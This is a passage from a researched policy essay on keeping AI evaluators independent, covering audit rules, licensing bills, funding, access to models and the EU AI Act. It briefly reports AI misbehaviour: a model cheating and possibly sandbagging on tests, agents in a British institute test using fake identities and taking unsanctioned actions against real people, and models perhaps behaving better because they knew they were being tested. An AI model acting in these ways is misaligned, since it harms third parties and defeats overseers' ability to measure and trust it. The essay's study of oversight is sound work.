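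American law requires certain audit partners to rotate off a client but lets their firm stay. The rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, from the American securities regulator (the SEC), limit these partners to five or seven consecutive years with a client, depending on their role. The limit is five years for the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit, according to FindLaw. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make the firms rotate too, without success.

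The U.S. Congress (2002) required partner rotation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act's list of services that auditors can't sell to clients is much like the EU's, and the client's audit committee must normally approve any other services in advance. Auditors must also wait a year before taking a top finance job at a client. Bans on shareholdings are standard too. Brundage and colleagues note that American audit rules forbid individual auditors to have a direct financial stake in a company they audit.

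The Act's largest change was to end the profession's self-regulation. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, a nonprofit body that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The SEC must approve the board's rules and budget. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory levy, in proportion to their market value:

company's fee = amount the board needs × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all listed companies)

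If the board needed $200 million and a company made up 1% of the total market value, that company would pay $2 million. The levy funds only the board, and each company still pays for its own audit.

Gujarat also had rotation and certification, but its auditors still filed false reports, probably in part because the regulator made little use of the audits and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The part of the American system most like the repeat readings the researchers added is an oversight board that reopens a sample of finished audits. If AI auditing could borrow only one rule from financial audit, this kind of inspection would probably be a better choice than rotation, which is also hard to carry out with so few qualified firms.

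### Shares, fees and job moves

Brundage and colleagues adapt these rules to AI auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations the rules would govern, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it.

They propose that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the developer under audit and should disclose any indirect conflict. Everyone else on the audit may hold equity but should disclose it.

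A practical argument against excluding everyone with a conflict of interest is that it could leave too few qualified auditors. Many people who understand advanced models own shares in the companies that build them, often because they used to work there. Some can't easily sell, since many of these companies are still private. Index funds raise a further difficulty, because an auditor with an ordinary pension may own a small part of a developer without having chosen to.

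Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule that would bar people from taking any part in evaluating a company if they or a close relative hold direct equity in it. They would also not let evaluators sell advice to the companies they test, or sell them help with fixing the problems they find.

The stricter rule seems better for the people who run the tests and judge the results. A lead auditor relies on the testers' work, and the forensic experts' scores shifted even though they had much less than a personal fortune at stake. But excluding former insiders altogether would waste their knowledge. One who still owns shares could tell the team where to look for problems and leave the testing to others. A warning from a shareholder is also more believable than reassurance, because it goes against the shareholder's own interest.

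Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Financial audit often sets the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that those figures would work for AI. That doubt is reasonable, because a firm whose whole income comes from developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay within a 15% limit, and ten to stay within 10%. Few specialist evaluators could find that many frontier developers to work for. A large consultancy with thousands of other clients would easily meet either limit, so a strict rule might shift the work to big general firms and away from the specialists who know most about it.

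A specialist evaluator could get below the limit by taking grants or by testing products for companies that don't develop frontier models. It would then depend less on frontier developers for money, but it would still need them for access to unreleased models.

Job moves between developers and auditors raise a similar problem, and Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, they suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. They recognise that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. One remedy they mention is requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which research has linked to better results in financial audit.

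Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues describe the Forum's AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and the Forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues also cite AEF-1 for the rule that payment should not depend on an evaluation's results.

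Disclosure is easy and lets readers see the most obvious ties, but they still have to guess how much to discount a report. If every evaluator in a small field discloses that it depends on the same few developers, readers can't find a more independent one. A ban on payment by results does not address the more likely pressure, which is the evaluator's hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and want the field to move away from direct payment by developers before it grows much larger.

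### Friendships, beliefs and politics

Rules about owning shares can't remove an outlook that evaluators and developers have in common. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a September 2026 analysis for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, which describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers and warns of a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny.

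Beliefs can also affect who takes the work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would accept death penalty cases. Most (140) would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would refuse all three. Another 18 would work for the defence, or the defence and the court, but not the prosecution, and they were the most strongly opposed to the death penalty. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. So a group of experts can lean one way before anyone has paid or briefed them.

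In AI, this kind of selection could work in either direction. People who think developers are reckless may refuse to work for them, which would leave the job to people who are more sympathetic. Others may choose safety testing because they already expect advanced AI to be dangerous, and they may be quick to read an odd result as a threat.

Kalkar and colleagues are more worried about the second group. They think current proposals focus too narrowly on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms, such as a flawed system for screening job applicants. That view is itself contested, and critics could just as fairly call an evaluator who held it ideological. The paper's standard is more useful than its example. It allows evaluators to have views about AI, as long as those views don't determine the findings in advance.

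A government that licenses evaluators could also favour those who share its view of AI or of a particular company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the licensing body from political shifts and funding restrictions. They say disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but they leave political and ideological conflicts largely to future research because these are harder to identify and contain.

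Some of their other proposals would help anyway. Before testing began, an evaluator would record the question, the methods and the evidence needed, and would then explain any later change. This would make it harder to choose a test for the answer it gives. They also suggest hiding proficiency tests in routine work, as forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators wouldn't know which cases were real. For AI, examiners could plant a flaw in a model. Hidden tests would catch both lenient and alarmist evaluators, whatever the cause of their bias.

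### Licences for private verifiers

American legislators have passed or proposed laws on independent verification organisations, which are private AI evaluators with an official licence or designation. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed these laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Measure | Stage | Who licenses or approves verifiers | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | No |
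| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Nobody named | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | State Attorney General | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute | It outlines audits twice a year |
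| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year, for very large developers |

The state measures mostly regulate verifiers without creating demand for their services. Illinois does create demand, but it doesn't license verifiers. California has passed a second law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether verification organisations would be useful.

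Ohio's bill deals most directly with independence. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could later lose the licence if it stopped being independent or its methods became obsolete. The Great American AI Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. That might make verifiers less afraid that a developer will sue them, but it would leave someone harmed by a careless audit with little recourse.

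A draft bill from Anthropic takes the opposite approach. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence. Kalkar and colleagues add that the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

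There is a reasonable case against licensing evaluators now. Kalkar and colleagues themselves accept that there are not yet agreed standards for evaluators or institutions to apply them, so a licence might show little more than that an evaluator's paperwork is in order. Licensing could also shut out small newcomers, and it would give the government power over who may criticise a model, which matters if the government is the developer's customer or is in dispute with the developer.

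They answer that licensing can start with what an official can check now, such as expertise, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, and add tests of competence later. Each licence would cover a defined kind of work, so a verifier of classroom software wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking abilities. This gradual approach is more convincing than full licensing at once or no licensing. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, where so much would depend on the evaluator's finding, somebody should at least check that the evaluator has no stake in the developer.

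Even a good licence doesn't settle who picks the verifier. A developer that can choose among five licensed verifiers can choose the most lenient one. In Gujarat, auditors misreported pollution even though all of them were certified.

### Payment by the developer, by a levy or by the state

Having developers pay for evaluations has advantages. The company that creates the risk bears the cost, funding grows with the number of models, and no parliament has to approve it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a voluntary accord that keeps this arrangement.

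Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the company being evaluated pays and picks the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

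But developers could pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the authority may appoint the expert itself. A regulator could appoint AI evaluators and bill developers in the same way, without setting up a new fund.

A pooled levy separates the two more completely. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the law would require developers to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay evaluators. Evaluators would bid for the work with a testing plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. Part of the fund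 would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the scheme would not pay evaluators more for accuracy. They would be paid as they completed agreed stages, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This is sensible while their accuracy can't be checked quickly by repeating the measurement. The reserve for repeat tests would then have to provide much of the incentive for accuracy that pay provided in Gujarat, so it should not be the first thing an administrator cuts.

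A levy would spread the cost among only a few developers. If a fund needed $100 million a year and charged developers in proportion to revenue, a company with half the industry's revenue would pay $50 million. It couldn't withhold the money after a bad report, but it could lobby for a smaller levy, and its complaints would be taken seriously. A levy would still be much better than a voluntary pool. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust protects individual board members from Meta, but the board relies on the company to replenish it.

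State funding removes the developer's money but brings back the problems of ministers, budgets and appointments. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps, which make it much harder to compete with developers for staff. Funding can also be mixed. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their medicines, while the agency decides whether to approve them.

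Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers might pay the evaluator, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. This would work best for ordinary losses. An insurer has less reason to pay for an accurate estimate of a disaster that its policy excludes, or one so large that the insurer would go bankrupt before meeting the claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single arrangement, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they call for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

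Taking away the developer's choice of evaluator is probably more urgent than changing who pays. A developer that picks the evaluator has some influence even if a charity pays, while one that pays a fixed bill to an evaluator it didn't pick and can't dismiss has few ways to reward a favorable report. The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose and who paid, so it doesn't prove this, but the skilled-person model shows that a legislature could take away the developer's choice first and create a levy later. The law would also have to require the developer to give the assigned evaluator access.

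## Access to models and freedom to publish

Even an evaluator with a fixed term, a secure budget and a legal ban on outside instructions has nothing to test if the developer won't supply the model. Most AI evaluators can only ask for access, and must ask again for each new model. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose its cooperation. Testers who fear this may soften a report before anyone asks them to. The Court of Justice of the EU was concerned about the same kind of "prior compliance", but towards a ministry rather than a developer.

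### From the first request to the published text

A developer first decides whether to let outsiders test its model at all. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each METR evaluation either "partnership" or "no company involvement". METR evaluated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers. The evaluations without company involvement include several of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free tokens, the units of text that customers normally pay for. Nobody can deny an evaluator access to a model with public weights, but the evaluator sees it only after release.

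A test that finishes after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. Sato, who worked on METR's GPT-5 evaluation, mentions an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the model came out. Evaluators without such partnerships have less early access. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found no record that any had access to a proprietary model before its release.

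Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its answers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it also got OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. This reasoning helps testers judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

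Developers also put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, and a tester who has to leave them on measures the filters and the model together. This shows what an ordinary customer could do, but not what a thief with a copy of the model could do. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual guardrails. For tests in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute switched off the developers' filters for cyber requests, known as cyber classifiers. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that some of the AI agents then took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and that the institute accepted that its own choices had partly enabled this. A developer may therefore have a good reason to ask how a tester will contain the model.

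The last constraints on publication are confidentiality agreements and the developer's review of the text. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" of METR's post. METR included the same notice in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato said that none affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public post "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

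METR deserves credit for printing the notice at the top. Readers still have to trust METR about the redactions, and a minister who treats the post as formal oversight is treating it as more than METR claimed it was. It also matters which department reviews the post, because a lawyer or security engineer can identify a trade secret, while a communications team's job is to protect the company's image.

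A company's approval can be limited to part of a report. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw the companies' unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies' approval then covered the non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The British institute went further in October 2026, when it published its own report on the July incident alongside Anthropic's. The institute and Anthropic disagreed openly about why newer models had behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Readers might never have learned of both explanations if Anthropic had controlled a single joint report.

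Leaving out an evaluator's findings can also mislead readers. Wählisch notes that a company can mention in its own model report that a government institute tested the model, without disclosing what the institute found or whether the institute thought the company's response was adequate.

### Seventeen days without new models

In autumn 2026, the British institute found that a foreign government could also affect its access.

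A warning had come in June, when the American government imposed export controls that kept two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign users. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington put the chances at zero. The controls ended on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval and was still working with the government on access for others.

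On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a cybersecurity and life sciences model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" while the company worked with the US government to widen access.

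The British government played the matter down. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Asked in the Commons about the missing model, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports both statements. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

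On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

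Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives the fullest account of what each side said:

- The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The senior official said that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The companies were American, the official added, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".
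- A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.
- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House press office did not answer either.
- Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model.

President Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

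On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes for the reversal, and that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

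Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 it was longer, at least 40 days from the launch. It is also unclear when the White House first made its request. Butcher describes the request as the cause of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, which would put it before September, but the press learned of it more than three weeks after the launch. The official's remark about a policy for every new model fits an earlier date. An earlier date is also consistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, if American reviewers had finished with that model first.

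The American position had some basis, since a government may reasonably want to patch its own systems before more people, even allies, can use a model that is good at finding holes in them. But a short delay for that purpose could have had a published rule and a deadline, and this one apparently had neither.

None of the European tests would have detected a problem, because no minister instructed the institute and nobody threatened its director or cut its budget. The two companies went along with a request from their own government, so the institute had no decision to appeal against. It got its access back because a British minister lobbied for it, which means it owed that access to a minister. But this also makes the case for separating an institute from its ministry a little harder to make, since a fully separate body might have had no one to lobby for it.

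### Designing a test without controlling the model

Adan and colleagues describe this kind of dependence with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into two kinds. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which harms count and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and models that a test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, including how long they last and who can withdraw them. Adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the test, and whether the test suits the place where people will use the model. Power, access and adequacy together determine how independent the evaluator is.

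The two kinds of power combine in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's institute in the 2025 exercise on AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a test of models in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
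| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in joint testing |

Among the twelve African projects, control over design alone never led to more than partial independence. The only two that reached a high level, Sunbird and the South African SAfriSenti project, also controlled their own resources. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also relied on public documents, so they would have missed any role that nobody wrote down.

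In three joint exercises by ten national institutes, the institutes that led also ran the models. Neither Canada, a rich country, nor Kenya has any documented model runs in these exercises, so money doesn't fully explain who ran the models. It also matters who controls the tools. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice its errors had the least control over the scoring.

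The framework is weakest in how it treats institutes like Britain's. For the joint exercises, Adan and colleagues looked at whether an institute ran the models, so the British one appears to control its infrastructure. For the African projects, they used a stricter rule, under which resources count as the evaluator's own only if a provider can't withdraw them at will. The British institute has public money and designs its own tests, but somebody else can take away the models it tests. Under the stricter rule, that puts it in the same position as AfroBench, which ran on free computing credits.

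They suggest conditions for joint tests and access programmes, such as written terms that last several years, direct access to the models and a right to publish separately. Such a signed agreement might have made Anthropic's September decision harder, since the company would have had to break a promise instead of just not offering the model.

### Protection for outside researchers

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer and use the same product as any customer. Adan and colleagues note that these researchers risk losing access or facing legal threats if they probe a model for dangerous behaviour. They cite calls for protection, including *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues. A safe harbour is a rule that shields people from penalties if they meet certain conditions.

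Legal protection for AI researchers would need to cover account closures as well as lawsuits. A promise not to sue is little use to a researcher if the company closes their account after fifty requests for malware. A criminal's requests may look exactly the same, so the company needs some way to recognise researchers, such as advance registration. It can fairly require them to report serious flaws privately before publishing and to avoid harming other users. But it would be better for a university, regulator or research funder to vet the researchers, because a company that did so would be choosing its own critics.

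A safe harbour protects researchers who can already reach the model, but it doesn't give anyone deeper access. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) take as their model the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a way to get data from large online platforms and search engines. The AI Act has no equivalent, and they want lawmakers to amend it to give researchers and civil society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They would also extend access under the Digital Services Act to campaign groups and investigative journalists.

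Hartmann and colleagues define a third-party audit as one by an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not qualify because of the non-disclosure agreement, even though METR was not paid for it. That seems too strict, since testers of an unreleased model have to promise someone confidentiality. A better criterion would be whether the contract lets the developer approve the findings. The audits Hartmann and colleagues have in mind mostly take place after release, so they would supplement pre-release testing rather than replace it.

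### Should access be voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is how much companies have shared under it. METR reported that OpenAI's answers to its checklist on GPT-5 made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Four competing companies gave access to internal models for the Frontier Risk Report. A company that shares information only because a law requires it may send just what the law lists and have its lawyers answer every question. Engineers who trust a tester may mention that a result looks odd, which is hard to require by law.

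There is also no documented case of an institute softening a finding to keep its access. The British institute's October report is evidence against such softening, since it publicly contradicted Anthropic less than two weeks after news that the institute's access was coming back.

The argument for a legal right of access doesn't depend on proof that any evaluator has given in to a company. On 4 August 2026, the British institute disclosed that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions recorded in the institute's July tests. Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access to it. None of the reporting connects the two events, and pressure from Washington is a much more likely explanation. But a company with no legal duty to provide access doesn't have to explain a refusal, so the institute's staff can't be certain that this one wasn't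 a penalty for the disclosure. A legal right of access would remove that uncertainty.

A right would also have helped in September, because the White House had only made a request and a British legal duty would have given the companies a reason to refuse it. It would have helped much less in June, when the export controls were binding American law. A developer caught between the two countries' laws might have pulled its products from Britain. This risk limits what any country without its own leading developers can demand. The EU, whose AI Office has a statutory power to evaluate general-purpose models, at least has a larger market to bargain with.

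Developers also seem to dislike informal, case-by-case pressure from officials. When Anthropic suspended its two models in June, it asked for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI objected that government control of access should not become "the long-term default". Both statements concerned permission to release models, not testers' rights, and neither commits the company to supporting an access law.

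A legal minimum for access and publication, with voluntary cooperation on top, looks better than either approach alone. Developers could still reward friendly evaluators with extra information, so evaluators would still have some incentive to please them. But an evaluator that lost the extra information could still test the model and publish its findings, which is what outsiders rely on.

### What an access law would need to contain

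The law should name the developers it covers, the event that triggers the duty to provide access, and a minimum testing period. The trigger should be a planned release and perhaps also heavy use inside the company. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that an American executive order of June 2026 set out a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said later that month that the process did not exist yet. Thirty days might be a reasonable starting point for a compulsory version, with extra time if the developer provides access late or changes the model during testing.

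An undefined right to "access" could mean only an ordinary customer account. The evaluator should be able to require a version of the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning and, where a test requires it, access to its internal workings. It should also be able to put written questions to the developer, with penalties for false answers. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, already sets open-ended querying as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal. The evaluator must choose the tests and be able to repeat them after release, because developers keep changing models and their filters.

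In return, the evaluator should have to meet security standards. After July's incident, there is a strong case for an outside check on how a state institute contains dangerous agents. Testing on the developer's servers would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also let the developer watch the tests as they ran. The law would have to forbid the developer from using what it saw to prepare a model for the next round of tests.

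The developer should be able to challenge a demand in court, but a challenge shouldn't automatically suspend the deadline for complying, because developers could then sue before every release to gain time. If a foreign government asks a developer to hold a model back, national law can't cancel the request, but it should require the developer to tell the evaluator at once.

Institutes should have a duty to publish, because one with only a right to publish can withhold a report to protect its relationship with the developer. A duty also lets the institute tell an unhappy developer that it has no choice. The report should state the main findings, the methods, the number of attempts, and any access the evaluator asked for and didn't get, which would help readers judge a reassuring result. The developer would see a draft for a short fixed period and could correct errors and publish a reply, but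 neither the developer nor a minister would have the power to approve the text.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but this exception to the freedom to publish needs tight limits, because nearly every finding about a powerful model relates to security in some way. It should cover only genuine trade secrets and details that would help someone cause serious harm. Avoiding embarrassment or protecting a launch date should never be a reason to withhold a finding. Someone other than the developer and the ministry, such as a judge with security clearance, should decide what to withhold. The evaluator's report should mark each redaction, and each redaction should expire unless that person renews it.

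Suppose an institute finds that in 30 of 200 attempts a model gave useful help with a step in making a pathogen. In its public report, the institute could give both numbers, name the general kind of risk and conclude that the safeguards were inadequate. It would leave out the prompts, the answers and the step. A parliamentary committee with clearance could read the full version. If the developer fixed the flaw before release, the institute would include that in the report and state whether it had tested the fix.

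## What the EU AI Act requires, and whether the AI Office meets it

The EU's AI Office has the legal right of access that British testers lacked in September 2026. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different kinds of task, must give the Office access for testing or risk a fine. The right comes from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

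The Act's independence requirements vary by body. For some authorities they are as strict as those in data protection law, but the Act sets none for the AI Office.

| Body | Independent of whom | Ban on instructions | Protected term |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | The Act doesn't say | No | No |
| Authorities for police, border and justice AI | Everyone, including the government | Yes | Yes |
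| Notified bodies | Developers, their competitors and others with an economic interest | No | No |
| Scientific panel | Developers | Yes | Two years, renewable |
| Experts who test models for the Commission | Developers | No | No |
| AI Office | The Act doesn't say | No | No |

### The missing ban on instructions

Every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 70* requires both authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The matching paragraph of the preamble, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Recital 154*, repeats these words without explaining them.

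Article 70 has no rules on outside instructions, fixed terms or grounds for dismissal, whereas the General Data Protection Regulation covers all three and requires "complete independence". Article 70 requires states to provide "adequate" resources and report on them every two years, but unlike the data protection regulation it does not require a separate budget.

The drafting history suggests that legislators knowingly left out a ban on taking instructions. The Commission's original proposal called only for states to organise the authorities so as to safeguard their objectivity and impartiality. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a stronger amendment, which required the authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. Their members had to "neither seek nor take instructions from any body" and avoid any action incompatible with their duties. The final Article 70 keeps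 nearly all of this except the ban on instructions. MLex's *Civil society organizations call for EU's AI national regulators to be independent* (2024) reports that the Parliament argued for independent authorities during the negotiations and that governments pushed back.

Article 70 probably bars ministers from telling the authority what to decide, for example by ordering it to drop a case. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated freedom from instructions and pressure as part of the ordinary meaning of independence, and did not rely on the word "complete" to do so.

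The kind of indirect influence that the Court found in Austria would be harder to challenge, because that judgment depended on the requirement of "complete independence". The final text also regulates how authorities use their powers, but not how states organise those authorities. The Court has not yet ruled on Article 70, but an authority inside a ministry probably complies as long as ministers do not interfere in its cases.

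### What governments did with the wording

On 25 June 2024, before the Act entered into force, 34 civil society groups complained that governments were already choosing authorities too close to themselves. Their letter, BEUC's *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), went to Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC, Amnesty International and Access Now.

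The letter named Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, which also carries out the government's policies for developing digital public services. It also named the Agency for Digital Italy and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency. BEUC accepted that authorities under other product safety laws might belong to a ministry, but argued that AI was different because governments were competing to lead in the field and attract companies, which could make them slow to act on harm. It asked the Commission to state publicly that no government could instruct an authority under the Act.

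The weakest part of BEUC's letter is its claim that Article 70 is "very clear". BEUC was asking the Commission to read into the text a rule that the Parliament had proposed but failed to get adopted. Its stronger, practical concern is that an agency that promotes digital services in the public sector may find it awkward to report that one of those services breaks the law, even without pressure from a minister.

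Denmark and Italy kept to their choices. The Danish agency became the country's lead authority, and an Italian law of September 2025 gave the main roles to the two bodies named in the letter. In May 2025, Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) found that some other states were creating new authorities, while others were giving the work to existing ones, such as data protection authorities. Germany chose its network regulator, BNetzA, for a central role.

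Many governments were also late in making their national appointments. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the delay in setting up national governance made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament that by March 2026 several member states had given their data protection authorities a role under the Act. These authorities already have a protected head and their own staff. In another member state, an authority without these protections may do the same job under the same article.

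The Omnibus reopened Article 70, which gave legislators a chance to settle the matter. They changed only the paragraph on guidance, adding somewhat larger companies to the small ones it already mentioned.

### When the state is the user

The Act sets much stricter independence rules for the authorities that supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts and elections. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, states must assign this supervision to a data protection authority or to another authority that meets the same conditions. Those conditions come from the EU's 2016 directive on police use of personal data, which requires the authority to be completely independent and bars it from taking instructions. Its members must be appointed for at least four years, and a state may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the post.

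The Commission first proposed a looser rule that would have let states choose the bodies that already supervised their police, immigration or asylum services, however close those bodies were to the government. The Parliament wanted only data protection authorities to supervise AI used in law enforcement. The final version lets states choose another body, but it must meet the same standard of independence.

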